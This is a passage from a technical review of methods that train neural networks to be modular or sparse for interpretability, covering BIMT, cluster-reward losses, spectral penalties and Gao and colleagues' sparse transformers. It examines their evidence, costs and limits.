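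The transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer and 32 residual channels. It was given one example of a rule y = wx and had to apply the same rule to a new x, which requires working out w. To use BIMT on this network, Liu and colleagues allowed neurons to be swapped only within an attention head, made every layer use the same order of residual channels, and removed layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector, because it works against sparsity. The trained network was very sparse, but no single neuron encoded w. Pairs of neurons encoded it jointly and nonlinearly, so having few active neurons did not make each one easy to interpret.

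L1 alone accounts for roughly 70 to 80% of the rise in Q on the three formula tasks and modular addition, and for about half of it on permutations. On the other three tasks, L1 had little or no effect, and BIMT raised Q only to modest values. Unlike Filan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not compare their networks with shuffled copies, so the scores don't show how much of Q comes from the arrangement of the weights and how much from having few large ones.

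### Is a visible module an explanation?

The title of *Seeing Is Believing* suggests that people can understand a network better once they can see its modules. In the permutation task, the network had to combine two of the 24 ways to reorder four objects. BIMT left nine active embedding neurons, which matched an existing theory's prediction that networks represent such permutations as 3 × 3 matrices. One neuron was also easy to interpret because its value was 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones.

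The network used nine neurons, as the theory had led people to expect, but their contents did not match the theory. When Liu and colleagues searched for a linear map from the matrices to these neurons, the best fit left 56% of the squared size of the activations unexplained, and 100 random restarts gave the same result. They suggest that the network combines several representations into a sparser one.

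The drawings also hide small weights. Each line's thickness shows a weight's size relative to the largest weight in its layer, and Liu and colleagues note that the graphs look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. Those weights may still matter in combination. Part of the tidiness also comes from layout, since swapping neurons makes the drawing neater without changing the function. Two networks can therefore do the same computation in the same way while one looks tangled and the other clean.

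The wiring is also sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. In the modular addition task, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 to them clearly changed the later layers, though the modules stayed in mostly the same places. A drawing of one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to how another solves the same task.

A clear drawing still helps researchers form hypotheses, because it shows which neurons to test first. In the Two Moon network, deleting each weight in turn tested what the drawing suggested. Later studies tried similar tests on larger networks.

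### Automated circuit discovery

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT makes circuits easier for an algorithm to find. He trained MNIST networks in five ways and used the algorithm to look for the neurons that detect closed circles. The algorithm ran each network on a digit with a circle, such as 8, and on a similar digit without one, such as 3. It then copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second, and kept the neurons that moved the output closest to the output for the 8. He ran a second search for a detector of straight lines.

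| Training | Output difference, circles | Output difference, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 |
| L1 alone | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.955 |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.963 |
| L1 with locality | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.982 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.986 |

A lower output difference means the circuit's output is closer to the full network's. BIMT did best for circles, but for lines it was indistinguishable from L1 alone. Most of the improvement over the unpenalized network came from sparsity of any kind. The outputs also aren't on a common scale, so larger weights alone could produce larger differences. Nainani also reports faster discovery with BIMT, but the gain was under two seconds in a search of about 95 seconds. Networks trained with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much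 memory.

The search also relies on the assumption that the neurons it finds detect circles. A neuron that separates 8 from 3 could instead respond to ink on the left side of the image. Nainani also worries that training a network to use very few neurons may force unrelated features to share them. BIMT would then produce small circuits made of polysemantic neurons.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its hidden activations back into itself at each time step, so its hidden neurons can all connect to one another. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) arranged 400 hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid and trained them on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. They grouped neurons by how much their activity varied within each task, then checked whether neurons in the same group were close together on the grid. About 100 of the 400 neurons remained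 important after training.

This study included a shuffle control, in which Liu and colleagues moved the important neurons to random places 10,000 times and counted how many had no neighbour from their own group. The BIMT network had far fewer of these isolated neurons than its shuffled versions, while networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty looked no different from their shuffled versions. This contrast partly follows from the training method, because a neuron's position has no meaning without a penalty on distance. The result shows that related neurons ended up close together, but not whether the groups work independently, because Liu and colleagues did not remove a group to see whether only some tasks failed.

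BIMT also balanced error against the number of active neurons better than L1 did, but only on the two-dimensional grid. When the neurons lay along a line, the two methods did about equally well, both on these tasks and on a harder set of 84 tasks.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) describes a similar result by Achterberg and colleagues, who trained spatially embedded recurrent networks on a simple inference task with a penalty on connection length. Clusters formed in these networks too. A later study of this kind, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, found that only spatially embedded networks could predict measured brain activity, and only when the brain regions were in their real arrangement. Both studies address how brains are organized and do not examine whether people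 can interpret the networks.

### Modules that control movement

Soligo and colleagues ran the most direct test of function, using reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take. Their agents moved around small grids to reach a goal or a particular key, and in two of the three games also had to avoid moving obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They replaced the L1-style penalty with

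λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

The logarithmic penalty favours one large weight over several small ones. Under L1, two weights of 1 incur the same penalty as one weight of 2. Under log(|w| + 1), the two weights incur a total penalty of 1.39, and the single weight incurs 1.10. After training, the smallest weights were removed and the network was trained further without the penalty.

The networks formed modules for different directions of movement. To find these automatically, Soligo and colleagues first ran a standard clustering algorithm on the weights. At the strongest penalty, an average of 80% of a module's connection weight stayed inside it. But these modules only weakly matched groups based on correlated activity, with an agreement of 0.38, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance. The researchers then repeatedly merged neighbouring modules to improve both numbers, which rose to 95% and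 0.72. When they left the input neurons out of the initial clustering and assigned them to modules before merging, the agreement reached 0.83. Because the merging is designed to improve these scores, the increase is not independent evidence of modularity.

The better evidence comes from disabling modules. Soligo and colleagues set all the weights in one module to −50 and watched the agent for 10,000 episodes.

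| Network | Direction the module controls | Share of moves in that direction, before → after | Success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | Forward/backward | 36% → 6% | 77% → 40% |
| 3D obstacles | Left/right | 43% → 6% | 77% → 45% |
| 3D obstacles | Up/down | 21% → 6% | 77% → 53% |
| Keys, strong penalty | Up/down | 51% → 2% | 94% → 35% |
| Keys, strong penalty | Left/right | 49% → 3% | 94% → 39% |
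| Keys, weak penalty | Up/down | 50% → 5% | 99% → 40% |
| Keys, weak penalty | Left/right | 50% → 28% | 99% → 16% |

Each module mostly controlled one direction, though the separation was less clean when the penalty was weak. In the obstacle game, the agents did not become more likely to crash on a given move, which suggests that the remaining modules still worked sensibly. The test did not compare the modules with random groups of weights, and −50 is a very large change. Soligo and colleagues expect changing activations to be more informative in complex networks.

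The researchers also trained networks without the distance term or without swaps. The distance term and swaps both made modules more isolated, but the benefit shrank as the penalty grew, probably because a very sparse network has to use separate paths anyway. Only the distance term improved the match between wiring and activity, which is the clearest sign in these studies that locality has a benefit beyond that of sparsity. By the point where modules appeared, the average success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games, but by only 0.8% in the key game.

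A readable drawing of a network can expose a flaw in what it learned. In an agent trained on the video game Pong, the drawing showed a single module with strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent always follows the ball, so the agent had learned to rely on a cue that would fail against a different player. Other researchers had already found this flaw by another method. When Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained, agents could still win every game.

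### How far the method has been scaled

All these networks are tiny by current standards. Liu and colleagues ran every experiment in *Seeing Is Believing* on a laptop-class processor in at most two hours. The paper leaves open whether BIMT would work on large language models and lists several obstacles. Connection graphs become unreadable as networks grow, the swaps add computation, and swapping one layer at a time cannot fix a poor arrangement that spans several layers. Someone also has to choose the space in which the neurons lie. Layer normalization, which most language models use, is a further problem for transformers.

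Instead of swapping neurons, training can adjust their positions. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) does this and also scales an L1 penalty by distance. The penalty acts only on the weights, so training moves neurons to improve task performance, not directly to shorten connections.

Two related methods have been applied to larger language models. *Topoformer* (2025) imposes local connectivity on a version of BERT, an older language model, with little loss of performance. *TopoLM* (2024) trains a 12-block transformer with an added loss that favours similar responses in neighbouring units, as an easily computed proxy for short wiring. Language models of this size can therefore work with a spatial layout. However, TopoLM's loss does not limit how many connections a unit has, and it could encourage the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found in networks trained with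 dropout.

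## Training a network to split into clusters

A locality penalty produces groups indirectly, by discouraging long connections. The methods in this section favour groups directly, without giving neurons positions. They either reward a network for keeping its connection weight inside groups or start it with groups already in place.

### A penalty on eigenvalues and a clustered start

Filan and colleagues tried both approaches in 2021. Their penalty adds the second, third and fourth eigenvalues from spectral clustering to the training loss, because a small k-th eigenvalue means the graph splits cleanly into k groups.

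Gradient descent can lower an eigenvalue λ because it changes smoothly with the weights. If we scale its eigenvector u so that Σ d_i u_i² = 1, the slope for the edge between nodes i and j is

∂λ/∂A_ij = (u_i − u_j)² − λ(u_i² + u_j²)

In the four-node chain used earlier to explain n-cut, the slope of the second eigenvalue is 0.83 for the weak middle edge and −0.04 for each outer edge. The penalty therefore mainly weakens the link between the two groups and slightly strengthens the links inside them.

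A ReLU network could lower this penalty without changing what it computes. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output the same but alters the graph. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size.

Their other method changes only the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of c random tags, multiplies weights between differently tagged neurons by a number β below 1, and multiplies weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With c = 10 and β = 0.6, the multipliers are 0.6 and 4.6. About 46% of the total weight size between two hidden layers is then between neurons with the same tag, instead of the usual 10%, and the average weight size stays the same.

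The table gives averages for fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on a small network (three hidden layers of 64 neurons, with images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels) because computing eigenvalues was slow. They tested the clustered start on their usual, larger network.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles | Test accuracy |
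|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Small, penalty, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Small, ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Small, penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |
| Usual, ordinary, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 98.4% |
| Usual, clustered start, unpruned | 8.72 | 10.07 | 5 of 5 | 97.9% |
| Usual, clustered start, pruned | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 | 98.3% |

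Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more than that of the networks. It made the weights more uneven but arranged them no better than chance. On average, the networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies only after pruning, and by then they were 3.8 percentage points less accurate than pruned networks trained without the penalty.

The clustered start worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. After pruning, an average of 48% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 74% in ordinary networks. However, the tags were assigned at random and fixed before training, so this result mostly shows that training can work around an arbitrary division and creates little pressure to undo it. Filan and colleagues measured the weights and accuracy of these networks but did not measure what each cluster did.

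Clustered initialization had little effect in convolutional networks. With a milder β of 0.8, small convolutional networks trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 10.15 after pruning, slightly worse than the 10.00 for their shuffled copies.

### Rewarding weight inside fixed groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure that needs no eigenvalues. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix W into k groups and pair the groups up, so that each pair forms a module. Their clusterability score is the share of squared weight that stays inside modules:

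C = (sum of W_ij² over pairs i, j in the same module) / (sum of W_ij² over all pairs)

With groups of equal size, a random matrix scores about 1/k, and a matrix with no weight between modules scores 1. Training minimizes

L = L_CE − λC

where L_CE is the usual prediction error (cross-entropy), and C is summed over all the matrices to be clustered. The paper writes the second term with a plus sign in one place, but only the minus sign rewards modules. It also gives λ as 40 in the main text and 20 in its list of settings.

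Either value makes the reward very strong. With four modules and λ = 20, moving from a random matrix to a perfectly clustered one lowers the loss by 20 × 0.75 = 15. A network that guesses among ten classes has a prediction error of only about 2.3. Training will therefore cluster the matrix almost completely, and the network will learn the task with the remaining connections.

The groups are arbitrary. In a layer of 64 neurons with k = 4, neurons 1 to 16 form the first group, 17 to 32 the second, and so on. Golechha and colleagues also tried choosing the groups by spectral clustering, based either on the weights or on how similarly the weights' gradients behaved during training. Clustering by gradients gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared with training. This makes sense for a network trained from scratch, because its neurons are interchangeable at the start.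 A pretrained model already has structure that an arbitrary division may split up.

Their tests covered several kinds of model:

- a fully connected network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons
- a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10
- a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113
- the pretrained language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-70m and a Gemma model, which they trained further with the cluster reward

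The addition transformer reached a C of 1 in every component while solving its task completely. In Pythia-70m, only two passes through the fine-tuning data raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 with four modules, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight.

A C of 0.97 can still leave substantial connections between modules, because C uses squared weights, so small weights count for very little. With four equal modules, three out of every four weights cross between modules. In Pythia-70m, these weights hold 3.4% of the total squared weight, which makes each one typically about 11% as large as a weight inside a module. They still make up roughly a quarter of the total when weights are summed by absolute size, as in n-cut (assuming that the two sets of weights have similarly shaped distributions). The reward's slope is also proportional to the weight, so it has little effect on weights that are already small and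 weakens links between modules without setting them exactly to zero.

Limited evidence suggests that training a network to split into clusters does not reduce its accuracy. Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance on the models and tasks they studied. For GPT-2, though, they looked for the highest C that each layer could reach before performance got worse, so their procedure partly ensured this result. They describe the clustered CIFAR-10 network as more than 95% accurate on every class. That figure probably refers to training images, because the much larger VGG networks that Filan and colleagues trained reached about 90% on test images.

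### Smaller circuits without specialized clusters

Golechha and colleagues measured the size of each class's circuit by repeatedly removing weights that did not contribute to recognizing that class, then counting those that remained. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more weights than the clustered network's, with the difference ranging from 33% to 90% depending on the class. On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuits were larger for all ten digits, by 38% on average but only 8% for one digit.

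Part of this gain is almost automatic. A 64-by-64 matrix with four perfect modules has a quarter of the usual weights, so any circuit that passes through it has fewer weights to include. Golechha and colleagues compared clustered networks with ordinary ones, not with equally sparse networks without clusters, so their result does not show that the grouping itself helps. They also counted weights rather than neurons, so we can't tell whether explaining a class would require understanding fewer neurons.

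It is unclear whether the circuits also overlap less. An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), described the circuits for CIFAR-10 classes as "different, disjoint, and smaller". The 2025 paper repeats this claim and supports "smaller" with measurements, but it doesn't report how many weights or neurons two class circuits share.

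To test each cluster's role, Golechha and colleagues kept one cluster on at a time and set the other three to zero, then set one to zero and kept the other three on. In the February 2025 version of the paper, they concluded that clusters specialize in certain classes. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. But these results came only from the clustered network, and any division of a small network into four groups will make some groups matter more for some classes.

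The comparison with an ordinary network removes most of the support for this conclusion. In the July 2025 version of Golechha and colleagues' paper, the clusters are no more specialized than those of the unclustered control. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, likewise summarizes the work as showing smaller class circuits but clusters that are no more specialized for classes.

The GPT-2 results suggest that the modules duplicate one another's abilities rather than specialise. Golechha and colleagues took texts on which the full model predicted correctly, kept one of the four modules on at a time, and counted how many of the modules failed on their own. All four failed on about 30% of the texts in the ordinary model, but on only about 1% in the clustered model. In the main text, they present this as evidence that a prediction often needs just one module. But according to the appendix,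 for many texts only one module failed, which means that each of the other three could make the prediction alone.

Duplication could explain why circuits shrink when clusters do not specialize. If several modules can each recognize a truck, a search for the smallest truck circuit can keep one and discard the rest. The full network may still use all the copies, however, and the module that the search kept may also recognize other classes.

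The wiring around the modules also does little to make them differ. In the CIFAR-10 network, the clustered layer that Golechha and colleagues show has 64 input neurons and 64 output neurons. The layer before it connects each input neuron to features from the whole image, and the network's output layer reads from all four modules. Each module can therefore receive evidence about every class and pass it to the output layer.

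The same wiring weakens Golechha and colleagues' theoretical argument that clustering leaves far fewer possible features for an SAE to search through. They base it on the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so four modules of 16 neurons can represent far fewer features than one layer of 64. But this counts only features that lie within one module. If all the modules receive the same image, a feature can still be spread over several of them, and a later layer that takes input from all of them can recombine it.

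Clustering also seems to have left the addition transformer's algorithm unchanged. The frequencies in its number embeddings closely matched those that Nanda and colleagues had found in an ordinary transformer.

### Why narrow links may not divide the work

These experiments don't show whether stricter separation would have produced specialists. In Béna and Goodman's two-module toy networks, specialization appeared clearly only when the modules were almost completely separate. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same with smaller modules of 25 neurons, where specialization was weak even with Q above 0.4, meaning that fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible links in each direction existed.

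The number of links between modules is a poor guide to how much information they can carry. Each module needs to send the other only one bit, while fully identifying a digit takes about 3.3 bits. A link carries a continuous value at every time step, so in principle one link could distinguish all ten digits. Seventy links are far more than the modules need to share all their information about their digits.

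Training also doesn't favor keeping that information within one module, because the loss depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how the modules divide the work. The correct answer is sometimes one digit and sometimes the other, so a module with information about both can answer in either case. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy rose as Béna and Goodman added links, although they attribute this to the extra parameters.

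They then varied the conditions to see what else encourages specialization:

- **Inputs.** Modules specialized much less when both received both digits than when each received only its own.
- **Size.** With shared inputs, the number of neurons mattered most. Modules specialized when they became too small to recognize both digits alone.
- **Data.** Strong correlation between the two digits prevented specialization, because knowing one digit already says a lot about the other. Giving the modules different kinds of images, such as digits and letters, increased it.

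The CIFAR-10 network lacked most of these conditions. Its modules all received information from the same image, and many of its classes share useful features, such as the wings of birds and airplanes. A cluster reward limits the weight between modules but changes none of this. Modules with the same inputs and enough neurons could learn the same things even if the reward removed every link between them.

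Another option is to penalize the information that modules share instead of the connections between them. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to reduce the mutual information between two groups of neurons, which measures how much the activity of one group reveals about the other. One task had two independent memory channels, so it was easy to divide, but neurons still responded to a mixture of both channels unless the penalty was applied. With the penalty, the groups took on different functions, and differences in their wiring appeared only later. The study used two predefined groups and simple tasks, but its results suggest that training for separate functions can also produce separate wiring, whereas a cluster loss can guarantee only separate wiring.

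## Training transformers with most weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which almost all weights are exactly zero. They limited only the number of connections, whereas distance penalties and cluster rewards influence where connections go. They did not give neurons positions or groups, or add a penalty to the loss. Most of their models have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. In their scaling experiments, the total number of weights ranges from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion, and the number of nonzero weights from 0.9 million to 14.8 million.

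### The training algorithm

The starting point is an ordinary transformer similar to GPT-2, which learns to predict the next token. The optimizer is AdamW, a standard method that keeps two running averages for every weight w: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Each step changes the weight by

w ← w − η(m/(√v + ε) + λw)

where η is the learning rate, λ shrinks all weights slightly, and ε prevents division by zero. Gao and colleagues added a selection step, so that training repeats the following:

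1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. If the root mean square of the gradient is above 1, scale it down to 1.
3. Update all the weights with AdamW.
4. In each matrix, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries.
5. Make an exception where step 4 would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights.
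6. Lower k slightly, until it reaches its target halfway through training.

The limit covers biases and token embeddings as well. This lets the researchers widen a model while holding its number of nonzero weights constant.

Suppose that only three of the five weights in a row may be nonzero, and that the row is currently (0.80, −0.30, 0.05, 0, 0). AdamW changes it to (0.79, −0.31, 0.04, 0.06, −0.01). The selection step then keeps the three weights largest in magnitude, which leaves (0.79, −0.31, 0, 0.06, 0), so the fourth connection has replaced the third. The set of connections can therefore change throughout training. But a weight at zero returns only if a single update puts it among the three largest. Otherwise it is reset to zero, although AdamW's running averages carry over to the next update. An earlier method by Jayakumar and colleagues keeps a full copy of the dense weights in the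 computer's main memory, so an excluded weight doesn't lose its value. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores possible sets of connections less efficiently than it could.

They also set AdamW's ε to 0.1, far above the usual 0.00000001. With the usual value, a weight whose gradient stays at 0.001 moves about as fast as one whose gradient stays at 1, because AdamW divides each gradient by its own typical size. With ε at 0.1, the weight with the larger gradient moves about 90 times as fast as the other. They give no reason for the choice, but it plausibly makes it harder for weights with little influence on the loss to displace useful ones.

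### Removing weights gradually

The number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, while the learning rate rises in proportion to 1/√L0. The table shows both schedules for a width of 2,048 and a target of one nonzero weight in a thousand, leaving out the usual learning-rate warm-up and decay.

| Progress through training | Share of weights nonzero | Channels an average neuron reads | Learning rate relative to the dense start |
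|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2,048 | 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 1,025 | 1.4 |
| 45% | 10% | 207 | 3.1 |
| 49% | 2.1% | 43 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2 | 32 |

A model on this schedule stays fairly dense for most of the annealing period, when weights are being removed. Between 49% and 50% of the way through training, the average neuron drops from 43 inputs to two. The learning rate peaks at the halfway point and then declines, forming a curve that Gao and colleagues call a "sharkfin".

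They found that sparser models need higher learning rates, and that annealing brought no benefit without this adjustment. A likely reason is that when there are fewer weights, each has to be larger to have the same total effect. If a neuron adds up r independent inputs with weights of typical size s, the sum has a typical size proportional to s√r. If r falls by a factor of 1,000, s must grow by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, to keep the sum the same size. Raising the learning rate by the same factor keeps each update in proportion to the weights.

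The evidence for slow annealing is mixed. Gao and colleagues report that removing weights over a large part of training helps substantially, but that some schedules that removed them within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. A bug also made the embeddings and biases go from dense to sparse over relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability, so the researchers left the bug in.

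High learning rates can make training unstable. Preventing this required gradient clipping (step 2 in the algorithm) and, at least when the rate was high, a warm-up that raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1% of training. A longer warm-up helped slightly more.

The minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron is meant to prevent dead neurons. Like the idle neurons in BIMT, a neuron whose weights are all zero gets no gradient and cannot recover. Many neurons died even with this rule. It also uses up part of a small budget of nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues found that it made the loss worse. Its effect on interpretability was unclear. They suspect that it preserves some useless neurons, which would make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic than it should, and they are unsure whether they would use the rule again.

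Most of these comparisons changed one setting at a time in models with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, and measured the loss. They therefore show what helps a sparse model predict text, but not necessarily what gives it smaller circuits. For example, training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

### Changes to the transformer

Several changes to the architecture are meant to preserve zeros or to keep easily explained work out of the sparse weights.

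GPT-2 uses layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each token's vector and divides by the standard deviation. This turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so every empty channel becomes nonzero. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm instead, which only divides by the root mean square and gives (2, 0, 0, 0). RMSNorm also has a learned scale for each channel, which one can multiply into the weights applied to that channel. Weights of zero stay zero, so L0 does not change.

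The AbsTopK function keeps the quarter of activations that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. It is applied to each block's inputs and outputs, to MLP neurons, and to queries, keys and values. At a width of 2,048, each block therefore receives at most 512 nonzero channels per token. The residual vector, the running total that the layers pass along, can stay dense because AbsTopK is not applied to it. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and interpretability, but too much worsened it.

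Each attention head has only 16 channels, so a model with a width of 2,048 has 128 heads. The researchers had the impression that smaller heads are more monosemantic, but they did not measure this systematically. Small heads also use the hardware less efficiently.

Some models also have attention sinks. An ordinary head has to distribute all of its attention among the available tokens, even when none is relevant. With two tokens that both score 0, each gets half. A sink adds a learned term to the denominator:

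attention to token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sink) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

If the sink is 3, each of the two tokens gets only 4.5%, and the head contributes almost nothing. Gao and colleagues found that sinks hardly changed the loss but led to cleaner attention circuits.

Much of next-token prediction depends only on the current token. In Python, for instance, "import" often follows a module name after "from". A sparse model would have to use many of its weights for such pairs, so the researchers added a dense bigram table that holds one number for every pair of current and next token. The model adds the current token's row directly to its output scores. The table lowered the loss, and its entries are easy to interpret because each concerns one pair of tokens.

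With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the smallest budget. The reported budgets therefore evidently exclude the table, and "one weight in a thousand" describes only the rest of the transformer.

Most of the models have no positional embeddings, the vectors that normally encode each token's position in a transformer. They still get some information about position because each token has access only to earlier ones. Leaving the embeddings out had little effect on the loss. In some earlier experiments, the researchers supplied positions through extra channels that the blocks could read but not write, and the attention heads' activations became sparser.

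### The training data

Gao and colleagues trained the models only on Python code that they generated with two OpenAI language models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Ten billion tokens of this code are especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to the full variety of Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part.

The idea came from TinyStories, in which Eldan and Li showed that very small language models can write coherent English if they train on simple enough stories. Simple code should likewise let useful circuits appear in smaller models. But the researchers did not test how much the mixture contributed, so it is unclear how much the results depend on unusually regular text. Code also has many strict rules, such as matching brackets and quotation marks, that suit compact circuits better than most of what a general language model has to learn.

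### Why not use a smooth penalty?

When only the largest weights are kept, a tiny change in a weight's size can decide whether it is kept. Louizos and colleagues' smoothed L0 avoids this by multiplying each weight by a random gate. The gate's value is drawn from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then values below 0 are set to 0 and values above 1 are set to 1. Each gate therefore has some probability of being exactly zero, and training can adjust that probability smoothly. The penalty is the expected number of nonzero gates.

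Gao and colleagues had to modify this method before comparing it with top-k. At high penalties, the model tended to switch off all its weights and could then learn nothing more. They set a minimum value for the penalty, so that removing more weights beyond that point brought no reward. They also initialized the weights sparsely at random instead of setting them all to roughly the same value.

Even with these changes, it did slightly worse than top-k, consistent with an earlier comparison on machine translation by Gale and colleagues. With top-k, researchers also don't have to search for a penalty strength that leaves the right number of nonzero weights. The test compared only losses, so it does not show which method gives smaller circuits.

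### The cost of irregular zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable capability, both in training and in use. Having few nonzero weights doesn't reduce the computation because their implementation stores each matrix in full and multiplies by the zeros too. A model that keeps one weight in a thousand therefore does about a thousand multiplications for each one that involves a nonzero weight.

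Skipping the zeros is difficult on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks. Their speed comes mainly from Tensor Cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on its Tensor Cores, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The chip keeps the Tensor Cores supplied with data by moving large contiguous blocks of each matrix from main memory to fast memory close by. Top-k leaves the nonzero weights scattered without a pattern. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 entries contains about 33 nonzero weights, so most of the memory traffic and arithmetic involves zeros.

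The general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, can process individual weights, but their peak speed is about 16 times lower. Based on peak speeds alone, they should finish sooner whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below 1%. The difference probably reflects the extra time needed to fetch scattered numbers from memory.

They also tried 2:4 sparsity, a pattern that recent Nvidia chips support directly. At most two of every four neighbouring weights can be nonzero, which lets the Tensor Cores skip half the work. This can at most double the speed, and the actual gain was usually smaller. It worked best with between 1% and 50% of the weights nonzero. A matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand fits the 2:4 pattern almost everywhere, but halving the work still leaves about 500 times as much computation as the nonzero weights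 need.

Different chips would only partly help. A processor that skips zeros has to send each weight individually to the circuit that uses it, and the wiring for arbitrary routes takes up space that a processor designed for dense networks can fill with arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks with irregular zeros can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

### Why training stays dense

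Fast sparse multiplication would help more in use than in training. For each weight matrix W, training needs three multiplications of about equal cost:

- W times the incoming activations x, which gives the layer's output.
- The transpose of W times the output's gradient, which passes the error back to earlier layers.
- The output's gradient times the transpose of x, which gives the gradient for W itself.

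W appears in only the first two multiplications. The third multiplies two dense matrices, no matter how sparse W is. So even if sparse methods made the first two take no time, the matrix arithmetic of training would be at most three times as fast.

Most of the third product is wasted, since only the entries for surviving weights have a lasting effect. But the algorithm must update every weight before it can determine which ones survive. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights will survive, or recomputing the full gradient only at widely spaced steps, as Evci and colleagues did in earlier work on sparse training.

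Weights set to zero also take up memory during training, and AdamW keeps two running averages for each of them. For a model with 1.9 billion weights, the weights, gradients and averages take about 30 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing them for only the 14.8 million nonzero weights would take about 0.24 gigabytes, plus some space to record their positions. The researchers tried storing only the most important averages, but this noticeably harmed training. They list simpler optimizers with fewer averages as possible alternatives. Annealing would still need the full matrices at first, because the model starts dense.

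Finding the largest entries also took significant time. The standard routine sorts the numbers, and the researchers made this step much faster by searching for the right threshold instead. An approximate method should be faster still, as long as the last few training steps use the exact one. But one approximate method divided the entries into groups that happened to line up with the rows of the matrix, which imposed an unintended structure on the weights and made training worse.

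The main training runs used few of these improvements, because using sparse routines throughout would have required redesigning the code in ways that slowed down experiments. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times therefore applies to research code and is not a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues consider the remaining engineering problems solvable, but doubt that the models can become drastically larger until someone solves them.

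### The limit on size

No model in the scaling experiments had more than 14.8 million nonzero weights. By comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has about 124 million weights. Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable "remains a challenge", and they left the abstract unchanged for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

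If the number of layers and the number of connections per neuron are fixed, adding nonzero weights requires a wider model. The number of nonzero weights grows in proportion to the width, but the size of the full matrices grows with its square. For example, a model with 14.8 million nonzero weights out of 1.9 billion would have to be ten times as wide to have ten times as many nonzero weights, which would bring its total to 190 billion. If its matrices were stored and multiplied in full, it would need as much computation per token as a dense model with 190 billion weights, although only 148 million of its weights would be nonzero. Keeping the width the same avoids this extra computation, but each neuron then has ten times as many connections, and circuits grow.

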